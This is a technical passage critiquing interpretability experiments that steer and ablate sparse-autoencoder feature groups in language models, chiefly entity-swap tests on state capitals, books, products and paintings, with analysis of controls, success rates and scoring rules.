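Features that fire on the same tokens can still have different functions. F4 and F6 from the running example fire identically, but one raises the score for "Austin" and the other lowers it. If each changes the score by 2, switching off both leaves it unchanged, however cohesive the pair looks. To find out whether a group has a single function, a researcher has to change its members' activations and see how the output changes.

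*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output, and uses the distinction to choose features for steering. Token lists record only responses to the input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) sets up a direct comparison between the two kinds of feature. It removes the features through which a probe reads a concept, then the features to which the model's behaviour is most sensitive, then a random set of the same size. Removing a set S from the activation vector h means subtracting what its features add:

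h̃ = h − Σᵢ∈S fᵢ dᵢ

The model then continues from h̃. A researcher could test a token-based group in the same way. If removing the group changed the output no more than removing random features did, the group would mark something people can read from the activations but which had no special role in the answer.

### The entity-swap test

Lindsey and colleagues changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing Texas features with California ones, but that was a single case. Birardi and Paulo turned this kind of swap into a test and ran it on 2,762 pairs of entities. For each pair, they did the following:

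1. They took a prompt about one entity, the source. For example, the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne is normally "Indianapolis".
2. They chose another entity, the target, such as Minnesota, and took the groups that their pipeline had formed for its prompt.
3. They suppressed the source's groups by multiplying their contributions by −2. They describe this as driving the contributions towards zero, although a multiplier of −2 would reverse them.
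4. They amplified the target's groups, by a factor of 20 unless they were searching for a better one.
5. They let the model generate ten tokens and checked for the target's answer, here "Saint Paul".

In this example the first word changed from "Indianapolis" to "St".

They compared the labelled groups with two controls. One used random features from outside all the groups, matched to the labelled features in number and layer. The other ranked each entity's features by their influence on its answer and took the top ones until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. These are the success rates:

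| Domain | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The last column doesn't always cover the same pairs as the others. For paintings, it covers 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, a lead of only five pairs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). For products, Birardi and Paulo give the number of pairs as 132, but the percentages fit 90 pairs, and the labelled groups succeeded on 50.0% of those.

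Neither control fully matches the labelled groups. The random features may differ from them in influence, and it takes far fewer of the influential features to reach the same total influence. Even so, the results for states and books are hard to explain unless the labels identify features that matter for the particular answer.

### What the headline figure includes

The 72.8% for states is the share of pairs for which at least one of many attempts worked. Each prompt involves three fields, which for states are the city that the model reads, the state as an intermediate step and the capital as the answer. Birardi and Paulo tried steering each field alone, each two together and all three, which gives seven combinations, and kept the best result for each pair. For pairs that still failed, they tried up to seven strengths between 0.1 and 20, then six more in the range where the output changed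 fastest.

The success rate depends heavily on how much of this choice it includes:

| Domain | All three fields | Best combination for the domain | Best combination for each pair | With strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.5% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 5.6% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

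For states, the biggest increase, 26 percentage points, comes from letting each pair have its own combination. A researcher predicting what a group would do couldn't know in advance which combination would work, so the 43.6% for steering the state and the capital is a better guide to how useful the labels are. Even that combination was known to be the best only after the experiment.

The controls had fewer attempts than the labelled groups. The random control used three sets of features per pair and the influence control used one, each with the same strength search. We can roughly estimate their success rates with seven sets by assuming that extra attempts would be independent and equally likely to succeed. The random control would rise from 0.7% to about 1.6% for states and from 7.6% to about 17% for products. The influence control would rise from 4.2% to about 26% for states and from 7.1%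 to about 40% for paintings. The labelled groups would still have a clear lead for states, books and products, but not for paintings.

The random result for states also has an unexplained inconsistency. At the default strength, random features succeeded in 4.6% of 7,350 runs, with three runs for each pair. Taking the best of three runs can't lower the success rate, but the best-of-three rate is 0.7%, even after the strength search. Birardi and Paulo may have scored the two sets of results by different rules. If the 4.6% is right, the best-of-three rate before any search would be between 4.6% and 13.8%, still far below the rate for the labelled groups.

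Their scoring is lenient as well. A swap counts as a success if the output contains the full answer, if the first fragment of the output is part of the answer, or if the output contains any word of at least three letters from the answer, apart from a few excluded words such as "city". As written, the rule would credit a model with "Oklahoma City" even if it only named the state of Oklahoma. Birardi and Paulo arrived at the rule by reading outputs that a stricter rule had counted as failures, so they could find missed successes but not false ones. They applied the same rule to the controls, so it probably doesn't account for the gap.

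### Features for the entity in the prompt

Birardi and Paulo report that steering the input field alone worked in 4.8% of cases on average, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate field and 24.7% for the answer field. These figures don't match the equally weighted averages of their results for the separate domains, which are 5.3%, 24.4% and 13.3%, but the input field has the lowest success rate in both sets.

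Including the input field often made swaps less successful. For states, adding the city to the state and capital lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. For books, adding the character to the book and author lowered it from 66.7% to 5.6%.

Token lists probably work best for features that represent a name in the prompt. A set of features that all peak on "Dallas" would score almost perfectly on peak agreement and might well score highly on token overlap. In this test, though, amplifying such features seldom changed the answer to the one their label suggests. The model may still use them, since it can't answer the question without the word "Dallas". The source city also stays in the prompt during a swap, so it may counteract the amplified features.

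### Removing an answer and replacing it

At the default settings, the source's answer disappeared in 92.8% of the runs with labelled groups for states, and in 83.4% of the runs with random features. In the other three domains, random features removed the answer more often than the labelled groups did. For books, random features removed it in 88.1% of runs and the labelled groups in 64.4%. When an intervention is this strong, losing the source's answer is poor evidence that a group's label is right.

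*ADAG* uses a gentler intervention, setting the neurons in one group to zero. Zeroing most groups has little effect on the answer, so those with a large effect are easy to identify. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" changed "Austin" to "Texas" on the Dallas question and had a similar effect on two others. On one, the top answer became "California" instead of "Sacramento", and on the other, it became "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta", with a probability of 96.5%. The consistent results across the three questions are better evidence for the label than any one result alone.

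Removing groups for particular places had less consistent effects. Removing "Dallas Texas" nearly halved the probability of "Austin", but removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only slightly below the 93% to 95% that remained after most other removals.

The experiments also produced evidence against some labels. One group is labelled as suppressing southern capitals. Removing it raised "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected, but left "Atlanta" at 26.6%, below the roughly 31% to 34% seen after removing most unrelated groups. On the prompt about harmful medical advice, removing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of harmful responses from 28% to 88%, and doubling its activations lowered the share to 20%, both consistent with the label. But removing "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful responses to zero, the opposite of the effect expected from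 its label.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* tests groups by both suppressing and amplifying them on its questions about capitals. Suppressing the group for the unstated state or country made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activations made it more likely, including on questions the model had first answered wrongly. The increase is more informative because changing random features can easily disrupt an answer but rarely makes a particular answer more likely. Repeating the test with random groups of the same size would show how much of the increase depends on having the right features.

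### Does every member matter?

For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic groups with groups that a person had made. They used Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, and varied only which Dallas features they amplified:

| Dallas features | Source states that switched to "Austin" | Average features per run |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
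| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| Top 10 by influence | 3 of 49 | 10 |
| Top 21 by influence | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Top 200 by influence | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

The shuffled groups were drawn from the same 22 features as the human groups and tested with the same seven combinations and strength search. Shuffling changed only which features each label selected, yet every swap using the shuffled groups failed. For this prompt, at least, extra attempts alone can't explain why the human groups succeeded.

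An earlier version of the experiment also shows how much the selection of features matters. In that version, the sets of influential features kept the automatic labels, so Birardi and Paulo could steer them by field. Steering the top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states. Without the labels, and with one combination instead of seven, steering the same sets succeeded for only 6%, 12% and 2%.

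The human groups did almost as well as the automatic ones with about one twenty-fourth as many features, so most of the roughly 97 features in an average automatic run were probably unnecessary for this result. The automatic groups also needed a higher strength (a median of 4.1, compared with 2.0), which would be surprising if all their members promoted "Austin". Some may do nothing useful, and others may promote different words.

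However, this result comes from only one target prompt, and every run, including those with the human groups, used the automatic groups to suppress the source. Those automatic groups averaged about 1,250 features per state. The experiment therefore shows that a few features were enough to install "Austin", but it doesn't show that a few were enough for the whole swap.

In another test, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name Facebook's founder when the prompt was about another company's product. They amplified the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential Facebook features, or all 67, and only the full set produced "Mark Zuckerberg". This seems to suggest that large groups are necessary, but a few well-chosen Facebook features might still work. Influence was a poor way to choose features for Dallas too, and this test used only strengths of 20 or more, while the strengths that worked in the wider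 search clustered around 2.4 and 6.9.

Two comparisons would give a clearer answer. Let E(G) be the effect of steering the whole group on the score for the expected answer:

gain over the best member = E(G) − maxᵢ E({i})

loss without member i = E(G) − E(G without i)

The swap experiments don't test whether the group has a larger effect than its strongest member alone, or what each member adds to the rest.

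Related tests exist for image models. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppresses eight selected features of an aircraft classifier one at a time. None of the suppressions changed a prediction, and the paper concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and image locations. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a way to test whether several features together can replace one. It removes a feature from one dictionary and compares the effect with removing features from a second dictionary, either the closest match or a set of up to eight chosen to reproduce the original feature's contribution. This could reveal a feature that the second training run had split, which a comparison of single features would miss.

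The members of a group need not work as a unit, even if removing the group has an effect that removing one member doesn't. In an invented example with two possible answers, the model scores "Austin" 3 points higher than the other answer, and three features each add 2 points to that lead. Removing one feature cuts the lead to 1, so the probability of "Austin" falls from 95% to 73% and the answer stays the same. Removing all three puts "Austin" behind by 3, so its probability falls to 5% and the answer changes, even though the model only adds up the three features' separate contributions.

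### What failed swaps reveal about labels

Some swaps fail because the strength is wrong, and those failures are weak evidence against a label. At a strength of 20, the output of many swaps targeting Oklahoma began with a fragment of computer code. In one set of 42 failures, 37 succeeded when the strength was reduced to 5. Failures are more informative when they persist at every strength and the answer is close to the right one.

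When Birardi and Paulo tried to swap Vermont for Kansas, the model produced "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas, but the capital is Topeka. The features in the "Kansas" group seem to represent Kansas cities in general. "Kansas" reasonably describes what they share, but it would mislead a researcher who expected the group to make the model produce the state's capital.

A swap from Windows to Oculus failed in a similar way. The correct answer was the first name of Oculus's founder, "Palmer", but its probability stayed near zero when the group of features that was supposed to represent the company was amplified. "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, reached about 55%.

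Other failures come from naming groups after tokens. The swap to Huckleberry Finn used one group of 64 features named "Finn" and another of 65 named "uckleberry", a fragment of the same name. The model produced neither Mark Twain nor a coherent title, and Birardi and Paulo think the two groups interfered with each other. They chose these examples for being extreme and explained them afterwards, so the explanations are hypotheses about particular pairs. They could test the Kansas explanation by checking whether the group promotes Kansas cities on other prompts.

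### Control and use

A successful swap shows that a group's features can control an answer when someone changes them strongly enough. The stronger claim that the model uses the group as one variable would mean that it has something like a slot for the state, which can hold Texas or Kansas, and that later steps depend on what is in the slot. Birardi and Paulo don't claim this. They claim only the first two levels of a three-level framework from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, and exclude the third, "full mechanistic identification of latent variables".

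This evidence calls for caution because the intervention can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, with some features reversed and others at several times their usual strength. The model may also reach the new answer by a different route from the one in the attribution graph, since the graph holds attention patterns fixed while the swaps let them change, and since features that play little part in the normal answer could have a large effect once amplified.

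Many successful swaps were also not clean replacements. Even with the best combination for each pair of states, only 34.9% of swaps raised the target's score at the first generated token, lowered the source's, and put the target ahead of the source. About 80% of these swaps counted as successes, making up roughly 40% of all successes for states. In the other successes, the target may have come out ahead because competing scores fell more, or its name may have appeared only later in the output.

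The state swaps use only questions about capitals, so they can't distinguish a group that represents the state from one that only helps produce the name of its capital. A better test of whether the group works as a variable would use several questions about the same entity. If the "Kansas" features represent the state, the same swap should also change the model's answers about the state's governor and neighbours, but not its answers about unrelated subjects.
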